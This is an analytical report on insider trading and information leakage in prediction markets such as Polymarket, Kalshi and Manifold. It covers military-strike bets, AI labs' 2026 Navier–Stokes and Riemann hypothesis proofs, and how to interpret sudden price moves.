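- the trader placed it shortly before the event
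- the trader bet almost entirely on one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs between February 2024 and February 2026. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate their anomalous profit at $143 million. They say this is almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out positions under $500 and can't detect insiders who keep their bets small.

The figure may be a lower bound on informed trading, but not on insider trading. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said he would count traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election as informed, since nobody else had their results. He described the method as just a statistical screen. The average profit per flagged pair is about $680, which is a small gain for someone trading on stolen information.

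Profitability is one of the five signals, so the screen was bound to favour winners. Mitts and Ofir report that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. If the bets were independent, a win rate about 7 percentage points above chance would be that extreme in a sample this large. Chance can't explain the result, but skill and selection could explain much of it.

### The Information Leakage Score

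A third approach measures how much of a market's price movement came before the news. The score comes from *ForesightFlow*, which Maksym Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, wrote in 2026. For a market that has resolved, the Information Leakage Score is:

ILS = (p_news − p_open) / (p_resolve − p_open)

Here p_open is the price when the market opened, p_news is the price when the news first became public, and p_resolve is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Suppose a contract opens at 0.20, trades at 0.60 just before the news, and the event happens. The score is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of the total price move happened before the news was public.

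A score of 0 means the price had not moved by the time of the news, a score of 1 means it had already reached its final value, and a negative score means it had moved the wrong way. Nechepurenko uses the score only if the market opened between 0.10 and 0.90, the total move was at least 0.05, and shifting the time of the news slightly would not change the result much.

The market on the AI extinction statement shows how much the score depends on the starting price. The market opened at 50%, soon settled at 10%, and stood at 59% shortly before the statement came out. The score is 0.18 if measured from the opening price and 0.54 if measured from 10%. Neither is close to 1, even though several people in that market knew the exact date.

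The time of the news is even harder to determine for AI launches. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI was preparing a browser, and the company posted its teaser three months later. A price rise in September counts towards leakage if the teaser is treated as the news, but as a response to public information if the Reuters report is.

Most documented cases of suspected insider trading involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline. For these, Nechepurenko uses the price one minute before the event became public. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, tried to calculate this score for eighteen markets on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. Only one had all the necessary data:

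| Requirement | Markets left |
|---|---|
| Iran markets attempted | 18 |
| The date of the event is reasonably certain | 16 |
| The event came after the market opened | 11 |
| The price record is available | 2 |
| The total price move was large enough | 1 |

The remaining contract was on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. It opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents just before the event on 3 April, so its score was 0.085 / 0.75, or 0.113, meaning that about 11% of the move came before the event. The price did not move in the last two hours. The event's recorded time is exactly midnight, which suggests that Nechepurenko did not know the exact time, only the date.

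Traders decided that the operation of 3 April did not count as entering Iran, and by 8 April a Yes share cost 0.2 cents. The next day, Polymarket's resolution process ruled that the operation did count. If Nechepurenko had measured the price an hour before that ruling, the score would have been −0.331.

A larger study, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), started with 12,708 markets on military action, company announcements and regulation, but the score could be calculated for only 88 of them and was stable for only 12. Two attempts to date the events agreed on the exact day only 58% of the time.

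The typical score was negative in every group, partly because the price of a deadline contract normally falls as time runs out. If a contract opens at 40 cents, drifts down to 20 while nothing happens, and then pays out, its score is −0.33, even though nobody misjudged anything. Correcting for this drift brought some groups close to zero and left others well below it. The method produced a score for only one of 32 markets in a list of suspected insider cases. That market, on US approval of a Bitcoin fund, scored 0.012.

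The score is easy to interpret, but the data it needs rarely exist, so for now it can't show how much information leaks across Polymarket.

### Bets on military strikes

Military operations are the closest parallel to a security secret at an AI lab. In both cases, an institution makes the decision, staff at several levels have to know about it in advance, and an outsider could use the information to do harm. The evidence of leaks is also strongest in markets on military operations.

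*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, published in April 2026 by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, covers 435,672 settled markets. It examines longshot bets, which it defines as those where one wallet spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win. Across all of Polymarket, 14% won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters.

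On 21 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, using decoy aircraft to hide the timing. Polymarket had contracts on whether the strike would come by particular days. Eight wallets placed 19 longshot bets worth $164,292 on the three contracts that paid out, mostly in the last few hours before the strike, and made $1.8 million. Four of the eight sold almost nothing before the contracts resolved, although they could have taken a safe profit as the price rose.

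The collective also found that contracts on exact days give insiders the best return. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet made about $9,000 on a contract for a particular day and about $1,300 on one covering more than a week.

The 52% figure is hard to explain by luck, but it is less solid than it looks. All 19 bets on the June strike won because of one decision, so bets that look like separate successes can depend on a single event. Traders may also have underestimated the chance of war, in which case a well-read pessimist would have done well too. The collective measured the timing of bets across military markets from when each market resolved, which can be days after the event. On the contract about US forces entering Iran, someone who understood the rules could have bought $2,500 of Yes at under 2 cents after the operation was public, making a successful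 longshot bet without knowing any secret.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to separate likely insiders from professionals in its August report, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. It examined 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 wallets and used the name "Orcas" for wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. The 152 Orcas in military markets had together won more than $8 million, an average of about $53,000.

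Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders (Whales) lost 2% and automated wallets (Bots) lost 1%. The Orcas' high returns aren't evidence of inside knowledge, because a wallet has to win most of its longshots to count as an Orca, which guarantees a high return. A more telling sign is that over half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. They were also more likely than other longshot bettors to deposit money from well-known exchanges and to convert their winnings back into ordinary money, which suggests that many weren't habitual cryptocurrency users. The collective couldn't identify any of them, because they often moved money through wallets that pool many people's funds.

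### Followers who amplify a leak

Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Whales and Bots bought heavily into positions that Orcas had already taken. The collective believes they were copying the Orcas, but they could also have been reacting a little later to the same public signs of war. Copying does happen on Polymarket. Some AI bots look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert their users, and people on Discord were telling each other to check AlphaRaccoon's account.

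Traders who copy an insider make a leak more visible, even if they know nothing except whom to follow. In the worked example of Kyle's model, the insider's purchase of 1,000 contracts raises the price by 25 cents. If copiers buy another 500, the price rises a further 12.5 cents, and people who never look at wallets may notice the move.

They can do it quickly. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that watched successful wallets and copied some of their purchases, spending about $1 each time. The blockchain confirmed the copies a median of 112 seconds after the original trade. In ten examples the delay ranged from 46 to 188 seconds. (The system ignored any trade more than 300 seconds old, so these figures leave out its slowest responses.)

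The copying experiment lost $3.04 of the $20.36 it spent. Of its 20 purchases, 13 cost more than the original trader had paid, typically by a cent a share. A larger simulation with 283 purchases made money, but it would have lost money without one successful cryptocurrency bet.

Jia and Sun followed wallets that had won at least 65% of their bets over 20 or more events, which excludes anyone who opened an account to bet on one secret. To copy those insiders, a trader would have to pick them out from other newcomers with no record, most of whom have no inside information. Insiders also have reason to dislike copiers, who push up the price while the insiders are still buying.

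*Price as Focal Point* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will speed this up further. Some trading programs already use prediction market prices to decide what to buy, so a leak about a military operation could spread into other markets before any person notices it. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is limited and its strongest claims are speculative.

### Could a foreign intelligence service read the bets in time?

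David Szakonyi, a founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, argues that if traders can see and respond to suspicious bets in real time, so can foreign intelligence agencies. The agencies would have to see the trade in time, recognise it as a leak and learn something they could act on.

If two academics can find a trade, decide to copy it and complete a purchase within about two minutes, an intelligence service can read one in that time, and some bets have left much more time. On 28 February 2026, according to Mitts and Ofir, an account called Magamyman placed its first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, at a price that implied a 17% chance. The bets on the June 2025 strike gave up to several hours' notice, and those that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke began a week before the operation in Venezuela.

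Recognising a leak is much harder. Nearly half of all longshot bets on military markets lost, so an agency that treated each one as a warning would often have been wrong. It couldn't just watch the Orcas either, because the collective identified them by their winning records, and most had no such record when they started. A cluster of large bets from new wallets is a better sign, but a rumour can also cause one.

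An intelligence service has advantages over a copier. It can compare the bets with satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from its own agents, and it may already suspect that an attack is coming. A false alarm might mean only a night of extra readiness for the service, while a copier loses money on every mistake. But a government that expected its enemies to watch Polymarket could place decoy bets.

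How much the agency would learn depends on the contract. On 28 February, Magamyman bet on a strike by the end of that day, so anyone who believed the bet knew that the attack was due within hours. Most of the contracts in Van Dyke's case had a deadline of 31 January. They gave more notice, but a reader could have inferred only that something was likely within the next month. Neither kind of bet revealed the route, the weapons or the units involved.

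So Szakonyi is right that a foreign intelligence service could read such bets in time, and it could learn something useful from a contract that expires the same day. The collective's announcement gives no example of a government that did so. Its claim that the market amplifies leaks "in a way that is impossible to contain" goes further than its evidence, which is a pattern of trades before two strikes.

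### What the studies found for technology companies

None of these studies estimates how much leaks through markets on AI labs. Gómez-Cram and his colleagues don't break down their skilled winners by subject, according to Nechepurenko, and they haven't released the list of flagged accounts that would let someone else do it. Mitts and Ofir mention the bets on OpenAI's browser and Google's search data as examples, but their summary gives no separate win rate for technology. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* groups company announcements with military action in its main results.

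There are a few partial comparisons. The longshot figures below come from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, the Orca count from its August analysis, and the rest from Nechepurenko's papers, whose "corporate" category includes product launches.

| Measure | Military | Technology or corporate |
|---|---|---|
| Longshot bets that won | 52% | under 25% (technology) |
| Orca wallets | 152 | not reported |
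| Resolved markets with at least $50,000 in trades | 3,970 | 1,711 (corporate) |
| Median time from the contract's opening to the event | 2.9 days (18 markets) | 4.5 days (5 corporate markets) |

Technology is one of the collective's nine categories. Longshot bets on politics succeeded 25% of the time, and apart from military bets, only culture had a higher rate. Technology's rate must therefore have been below 25%, less than half the military rate. This is some evidence that insiders are less common or less bold in technology markets. But technology contracts may also attract more reckless longshot bets, which would lower the success rate without reducing the number of insiders.

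The collective considers markets riskiest when a group inside an institution determines the outcome, and a product launch fits that description well. That alone doesn't show that markets on AI labs leak much. Longshots won only 28% of the time across all political markets of that kind, compared with 23.5% for elections and other votes, where there is little to leak. Military markets are unusual even among markets on institutional decisions.

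Corporate secrets may still affect prices. Gómez-Cram reports that a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of the results, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Employees who had seen the accounts could have contributed to the markets' higher accuracy, as could traders who noticed that analysts' forecasts were out of date.

An average for all technology markets could also hide a problem in a few of them, just as the 25% for politics hides the 52% for military action. A separate count for AI launches would need only the public record of all large bets made on release dates at low prices, and how many of them won.

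## Two mathematical breakthroughs inside AI labs in 2026

Searching trades for signs of insiders can only find secrets that somebody bet on. Another approach is to take secrets that labs later announced and check whether they had leaked into market prices beforehand. Two of the biggest came out in autumn 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis. Each proof showed what an unreleased model could do, so these secrets were about capabilities, whereas the earlier cases involved launch dates and celebrity rankings. Nobody has shown that a prediction market leaked either one.

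Both problems were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Until September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

### A rumour and 88 hours of work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out smooth can speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up. The Euler equations are a simpler version that leaves out friction.

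Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on blow-ups with the help of AI for about a year. They built on a method from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who realised that an outside force acting on the fluid might be enough to cause a blow-up. Scientific American explains that the official problem includes such a force, but most experts leave it out because they assume it makes no difference. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge used the method to prove that the Euler equations can blow up, which was a major result but not one of the prize problems.

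According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the new model to work on all the open ones, using large groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and message each other.

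The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including a blow-up of the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch, roughly 10,000 agents working as a group found a proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours.

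The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI had hurried to match the rumoured result, but later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved any of the prize problems. OpenAI says it learned that they had not only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to suggest a joint announcement, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too.

### The dispute over credit

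Buckmaster published a complaint together with his and Alpöge's results. OpenAI announced its proof on the morning of 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Buckmaster's main allegation, according to Scientific American, is that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem.

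Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes part of the complaint. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and that the company eventually agreed it had sent it after hearing about his work. He was also worried because he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. The company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

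OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair published it, and that it accessed no specific user data. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also says that the two sets of proofs differ significantly, and it recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

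The two sides also describe the talks differently, though both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to acknowledge the pair's priority. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

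The hardest question is whether a hint about the method reached OpenAI along with the rumour. OpenAI's proof depends on an outside force, which most experts would have ignored. The company says it used one because it gave separate groups of agents all four versions of the official problem, two of which allow a force. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the full explanation.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the broader question of whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work. If drafts in Codex helped train the model, that would be a leak of the method itself and far more serious than the rumour. But nobody has established that this happened, whereas OpenAI says the rumour helped prompt its attempt.

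Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working on the problem. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### The value of knowing that something is possible

A lab considering an attempt at a famous problem doesn't know whether current AI can solve it, and finding out is expensive. OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across all the problems they tried. Willison calculates that this would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

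An attempt is worth making if:

r × s × V > C

Here r is the chance that current AI can solve the problem at all, s is the chance that this particular attempt succeeds if so, V is the value of a solution to the lab, and C is the cost. Suppose a solution is worth $50 million in publicity, the attempt costs $15 million, and s is one half. A lab that puts r at 20% can expect a return of $5 million and should leave the problem alone. If it then hears that somebody has solved the problem using AI, and raises r to 80%, the expected return becomes $20 million and the attempt makes sense. The lab has learned nothing about the method. (Apart from the cost, these numbers are made up.)

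News of a rival's success can also lower V, since finishing second usually earns less credit. That mattered less to OpenAI, which did not intend to claim the prize and said it wanted to test its model and show the world how fast AI was progressing.

Willison compares this with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it. Anyone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can tell AI agents to look for it. OpenAI needed four days to act on such a rumour. Before agents could do this kind of work, a rival would have needed a team of specialists and possibly years.

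A leak through a prediction market could therefore be more harmful than the earlier cases suggest. An event contract can reveal little more than whether something will happen and roughly when. That is not much use to a competitor if the event is a browser launch, but if it is a mathematical proof or a new capability, knowing that somebody has done it may be the most useful thing a rival could learn short of the method. If the price of a heavily traded contract on Navier–Stokes had jumped in late August, every lab could have seen it.

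A rumour alone would probably achieve less than OpenAI's case suggests. The company says it started because of the rumour and a sudden improvement in its model, and it might well have tried the new model on these problems within a few weeks anyway. It chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own success with the Euler equations. Few other organisations could have run 10,000 agents on a model that good, so the same rumour would have been nearly useless to most people who heard it.

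### Contracts that did not fit Navier–Stokes

Even someone who knew about the Navier–Stokes work would have had trouble finding a good bet. Kalshi had a contract on the next Millennium Prize, and Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces its terms. They require an official award announcement from the Clay Mathematics Institute and a positive proof, not a counterexample or a disproof. OpenAI had shown that smooth fluids can break down, which the company itself classes as a disproof. The rules also forbid anyone with material non-public information from trading.

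Octagon AI notes that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution, so bets on an award before 2027 or before 2028 were likely to lose even if the proof was correct. An OpenAI employee who saw the proof on 5 September might still have thought that Kalshi's prices were far too low. In June 2026, they implied a 3% chance of an award before 2027 and a 13% chance before 2028.

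Polymarket offered a contract that would also have paid out if the institute merely announced that someone had solved one of the problems. According to Struct, the contract attracted 228 traders and $50,000 in bets, but it expired at the end of 2025. A market on Manifold, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, named the wrong company. It had 17 traders and stood at 22% in December 2025.

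Nobody seems to have reported a move in any of these markets between 15 August and 8 September. The price history of Kalshi's contract would show whether there was one, but it would be hard to interpret because traders had exchanged only 5,537 contracts by April. On 2 February, the price for an award before 2035 rose from 49% to 74%, then fell back to 58% two days later, although nobody had solved anything. A similar jump in late August would have looked like a leak in hindsight.

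For most of those weeks, no Navier–Stokes proof existed to be leaked. Buckmaster and Alpöge's secret work was on the Euler equations, and OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes solution for only three days before announcing it. The rumour spread without a contract, a deadline or any money at stake.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Anthropic's interest in it was public from 10 August, when the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described what happened when an employee who was not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis.

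Claude's first 650 ideas failed. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

Experts and Anthropic played this down, though it could have served as a public warning. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said a proof was no closer than it had been a week earlier.

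Anthropic probably wasn't hiding anything at that point. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a timeline that Alpöge published with the proof. It starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a mathematical result that Alpöge drew on, and ends on 16 November with the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. An insider could therefore have known for about six weeks that the work was going well, but for only four days that it had succeeded.

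Forecasters were far from expecting it:

| Forecast | Date | Estimate for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21 forecasters | November 2025 | Solved in December 2059 |
| Manifold, 16 traders | February 2026 | About 25% chance of a proof by 2028 |
| Manifold, 85 forecasters | June 2026 | 41.9% chance that AI resolves it before 2035 |
| Metaculus, a separate question | July 2026 | Solved in the 2040s |
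| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | October 2026 | Solved around 2050 |
| Metaculus, the same question as in July | Days before 20 November | Solved in 2035 |

The first row comes from Metaculus and the last from Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). The Manifold prices come from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and the data site CoinRithm.

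The Metaculus estimate moved in the right direction between July and November, but public news can explain that. In those months Anthropic published its partial result, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes and then released more than 700 other mathematical results in a single day. Even after Navier–Stokes, a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

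Polymarket came closest to having a suitable contract. Williams writes that prediction markets gave the hypothesis low odds, and he includes a chart from a Polymarket contract on which mathematical problems AI would solve. He jokes in the caption that he doesn't need to mark when Alpöge made his announcement. The price evidently jumped on the news and had made no similar jump before it.

### Why a quiet market proves little

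An insider could have traded on Anthropic's secret even though the price in that chart stayed flat. The price of d4vd on Polymarket was 0.2 cents two days after a Google engineer allegedly began buying. To find out whether an insider bought the Riemann contract, somebody would have to search the blockchain record for purchases between 6 October and 20 November, especially by new wallets.

A lack of insider trading would not be surprising either, because probably few people knew about the proof. Suppose that 50 people at Anthropic had heard it was finished, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of betting on it during those four days. The chance that at least one would bet is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. An observer who started the week thinking there was a 10% chance of a secret proof should therefore still have put it at about 9.5% after seeing no movement in the market.

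People who knew about the breakthrough also had reason to be careful. Anthropic was going public that autumn, so a scandal over a bet could have cost an employee with shares far more than a small contract could pay. The listing would also have made it harder to find signs of a breakthrough in other contracts about the company. If a contract on a high valuation had risen in price that week, traders could have explained the rise in many ways unrelated to mathematics.

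Most of the available markets also responded poorly to new information. The Manifold market on a proof by 2028 required publication in a prestigious journal, which can take years. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though he doesn't think it was anywhere near 2026.

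A separate attempt at a proof supports the view that these forecasts missed a lot of private information. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had written a draft proof of the hypothesis more than 900 pages long. Williams reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has problems, so his readers may have had good reason not to expect a proof soon. But at least some people outside the labs knew of a serious attempt, and the public forecasts still pointed to 2035 or later.

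Claude made a similar mistake. Mowshowitz describes someone asking it how likely a proof was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later reviewed its errors, and the biggest was that it had not treated the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless something has made them wonder. The same reasoning applies to a new market on an oddly specific event, such as the one on the AI extinction statement.

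### The jump in P versus NP

The clearest reaction in a real-money market came after the secret had become public, and it concerned a different problem, P versus NP. This is another of the Millennium Prize Problems, and it asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the implied probability on Kalshi of a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

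The new price was remarkably high. In May, Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* had stood at 45%, so Kalshi's traders now thought a solution within about 13 months was more likely than Manifold's had thought an AI solution was within 24 years. (The two markets have different rules and different traders.)

Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the right price for 2028. He was more confident that the prices for other deadlines were wrong. The contract for a resolution before 2027 implied a 16% chance that somebody would solve the problem and have the solution verified within 37 days, which he considered too high. He thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. If AI has an even chance of solving a problem in the next 13 months, it should have a much better chance over eight years.

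Public news is enough to explain the jump. AI had just solved the most famous problem in mathematics, and traders reasonably wondered which problem it would solve next. McKenzie did not bet, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than the typical buyer's. His doubt was sensible, because the price might have risen the same way if a lab had already solved P versus NP and its employees were buying.

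Whatever its cause, a price above 50% could affect what labs do. A lab that took the price seriously would have raised its estimate of r for P versus NP, just as OpenAI did for the prize problems when it heard an exaggerated rumour. The lab might then have spent millions of dollars trying to solve the problem because traders had overreacted.

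## How to read a sudden price move

When the price of an AI contract jumps, as the price of the P versus NP contract did in November, an outsider has to judge whether the people who moved it had inside information and, if they probably did, what the contract's event would reveal about the lab. A jump can be strong evidence that a launch is coming but very weak evidence that the lab has built something remarkable.

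### Did the buyers know anything?

Suppose a contract on a model launching by the end of the month jumps from 20% to 60% in an hour. An insider may have bought the contract. Traders may have seen public news that the reader missed, such as a screenshot of a test version. Someone with no special knowledge may have placed an order too large for the market. Or someone may have pushed the price up deliberately, perhaps to attract attention or to sell shares they already held.

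| Cause of the jump | Chance that this was the cause | Chance of a launch if it was | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Public news the reader missed | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Large uninformed order | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Deliberate push | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 47.5% |

These numbers are invented. The insider's 95% leaves room for a last-minute delay, and the 70% allows for rumours that turn out to be wrong. If the buyer knew nothing, the old price of 20% is still the best estimate. The last column adds up to 47.5%, so the updated estimate is more than double the old one but well below the new price.

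In Kyle's model, there would be no such gap between the reader's estimate and the price, because the market makers have already allowed for the chance that the buyer knew nothing. The calculation is most useful in markets that few people watch, where a wrong price can last. In a busy market, a reader whose estimate is far below the price should suspect that other traders know more. The forecaster who misjudged the date of the AI extinction statement lost despite reasoning carefully.

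The result depends heavily on the guesses about the cause. A guess of ten per cent that an insider caused the move is close to the one-in-eleven success rate of the coup alarm in Guatemala. Francis noted in *Prediction Market Odds* (2026) that about half of all large longshot bets on war succeed, so ten per cent would be too low for a contract on a military strike.

In a market with very few traders, the chances of the four causes might be 5%, 20%, 65% and 10%, and a launch would then be 34% likely. For a lab whose staff often bet on its secrets, the chances might be 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and a launch would be 62.5% likely. If the chance of missed news stays at 40%, the chance of an insider must be about 27% for the reader's estimate to match the new price.

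The easiest way to improve on these guesses is to look for the news. Suppose a search finds such news three times out of four when it exists. If the search finds nothing, the 40 points for missed news shrink to 10, and the four causes total 70 points instead of 100. The chance that an insider moved the price rises to 10/70, or 14%. The chance of a launch falls to 38%, because missed news was the main reason to expect one.

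A search for public information would have been useful in April 2026. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, reported that the contract on a launch by 23 April jumped from 61% to 86% at around 11:36 am the day before. OpenAI released the model by the deadline, but the leak from Codex was a public reason to expect the launch.

### How long false moves last

If the price falls straight back, the buyer probably had no inside information. A price that holds is harder to interpret, because other traders can be slow to correct a mistake.

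In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured how slowly prices recover by placing bets on Manifold that were based on no information. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price had risen by 5 points, bought No in another until it had fallen by 5 points, and placed no bets in the third. They recorded the prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

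The bets were very cheap. Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that holds n No shares and y Yes shares and sets the price of Yes at n/(n + y). When someone spends x mana on Yes, the program creates x new shares of each kind, then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to bring n × y back to its old value. If the program starts with 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana, or just over $1. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than $2.

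| Time after the bets | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes markets that had already resolved, where the bets could no longer affect the price. In the markets still open, 41% of the gap had closed after 60 days. A meaningless bet therefore still had about three-quarters of its effect after a week and more than half after two months.

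Earlier research suggested much faster corrections. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which found that manipulation had little visible effect after a short transition. They also cite Camerer's 1998 study, in which the effect of random bets on racehorses vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and the outcome of a horse race is known the same day.

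Part of the explanation is that traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they only partly undo a push they disagree with. In a simulation with 11 traders, prices went back only about 40% of the way. Traders may also learn from the price itself. Rasooly and Rozzi model this as:

new belief = λp + (1 − λ)π

Here p is the price, π is the trader's private belief, and λ is the weight the trader gives to the price (unrelated to Kyle's λ). A trader who privately puts the probability at 50%, sees a price of 55% and gives it a weight of 0.4 will move to 52%. If everyone gave the price a weight of 1, nobody would correct a wrong price.

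Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, 33% of the gap had closed in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. It had closed by 47% where Metaculus had the same question and by 23% where it did not, probably because traders could check the price against another forecast. (Both differences narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.)

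Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again partly reverted over six days, but the Yes group stayed above the No group every day.

A 40-point jump is much larger than any of these. Rasooly and Rozzi expect very large pushes to fade more, because other traders won't find them credible, but they did not test this. They also expect pushes to last longer in markets with a lot of money in them, where a correction costs more. An order book may correct faster than Manifold's program, since traders can change their offers without buying anything.

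Readers can also be too suspicious. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which managers made decisions using a market that other people might be manipulating. The managers used the prices too little, and suspecting manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Updating on what happens next

Suppose the launch contract is still near 60% a day later. This is only modest evidence that an insider or public news moved the price, because the effect of an uninformed bet can also last. A reasonable guess is that the price is twice as likely to hold after a move caused by an insider or public news as after one caused by an uninformed order or a deliberate push. To update the chance of each cause, the reader multiplies it by how likely the price was to hold under that cause, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

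The reader next learns that the jump took $20,000 of buying. One careless order is unlikely to be that big. Suppose insiders or people reacting to news are four times as likely as an uninformed trader to buy this much, and someone deliberately pushing the price is twice as likely as an uninformed trader to do so.

Finally, the price of a contract on whether the same lab will have the best model at the end of the month also rises. Public news would often move both contracts, while an insider might buy only one. Suppose that, compared with the other two causes, public news makes this second rise three times as likely and an insider's trade makes it twice as likely.

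| What the reader knows | Insider | Missed news | Uninformed order | Deliberate push | Chance of a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price jumped | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 47.5% |
| It held for a day | 13% | 53% | 27% | 7% | 57% |
| The jump took $20,000 | 17% | 70% | 9% | 4% | 68% |
| A related contract rose | 14% | 81% | 3% | 2% | 71% |

The last clue makes a launch more likely and an insider less likely. If the reader also searches for news and finds nothing, the chance of an insider jumps to 35%, while the chance of a launch barely changes, at 72%. By this point the reader has almost ruled out the uninformed causes, so the failed search mostly shifts belief from news to an insider. (Multiplying in this way treats the clues as independent. They overlap in practice, since a price that took $20,000 to move is also more likely to hold, so the true update should be smaller.)

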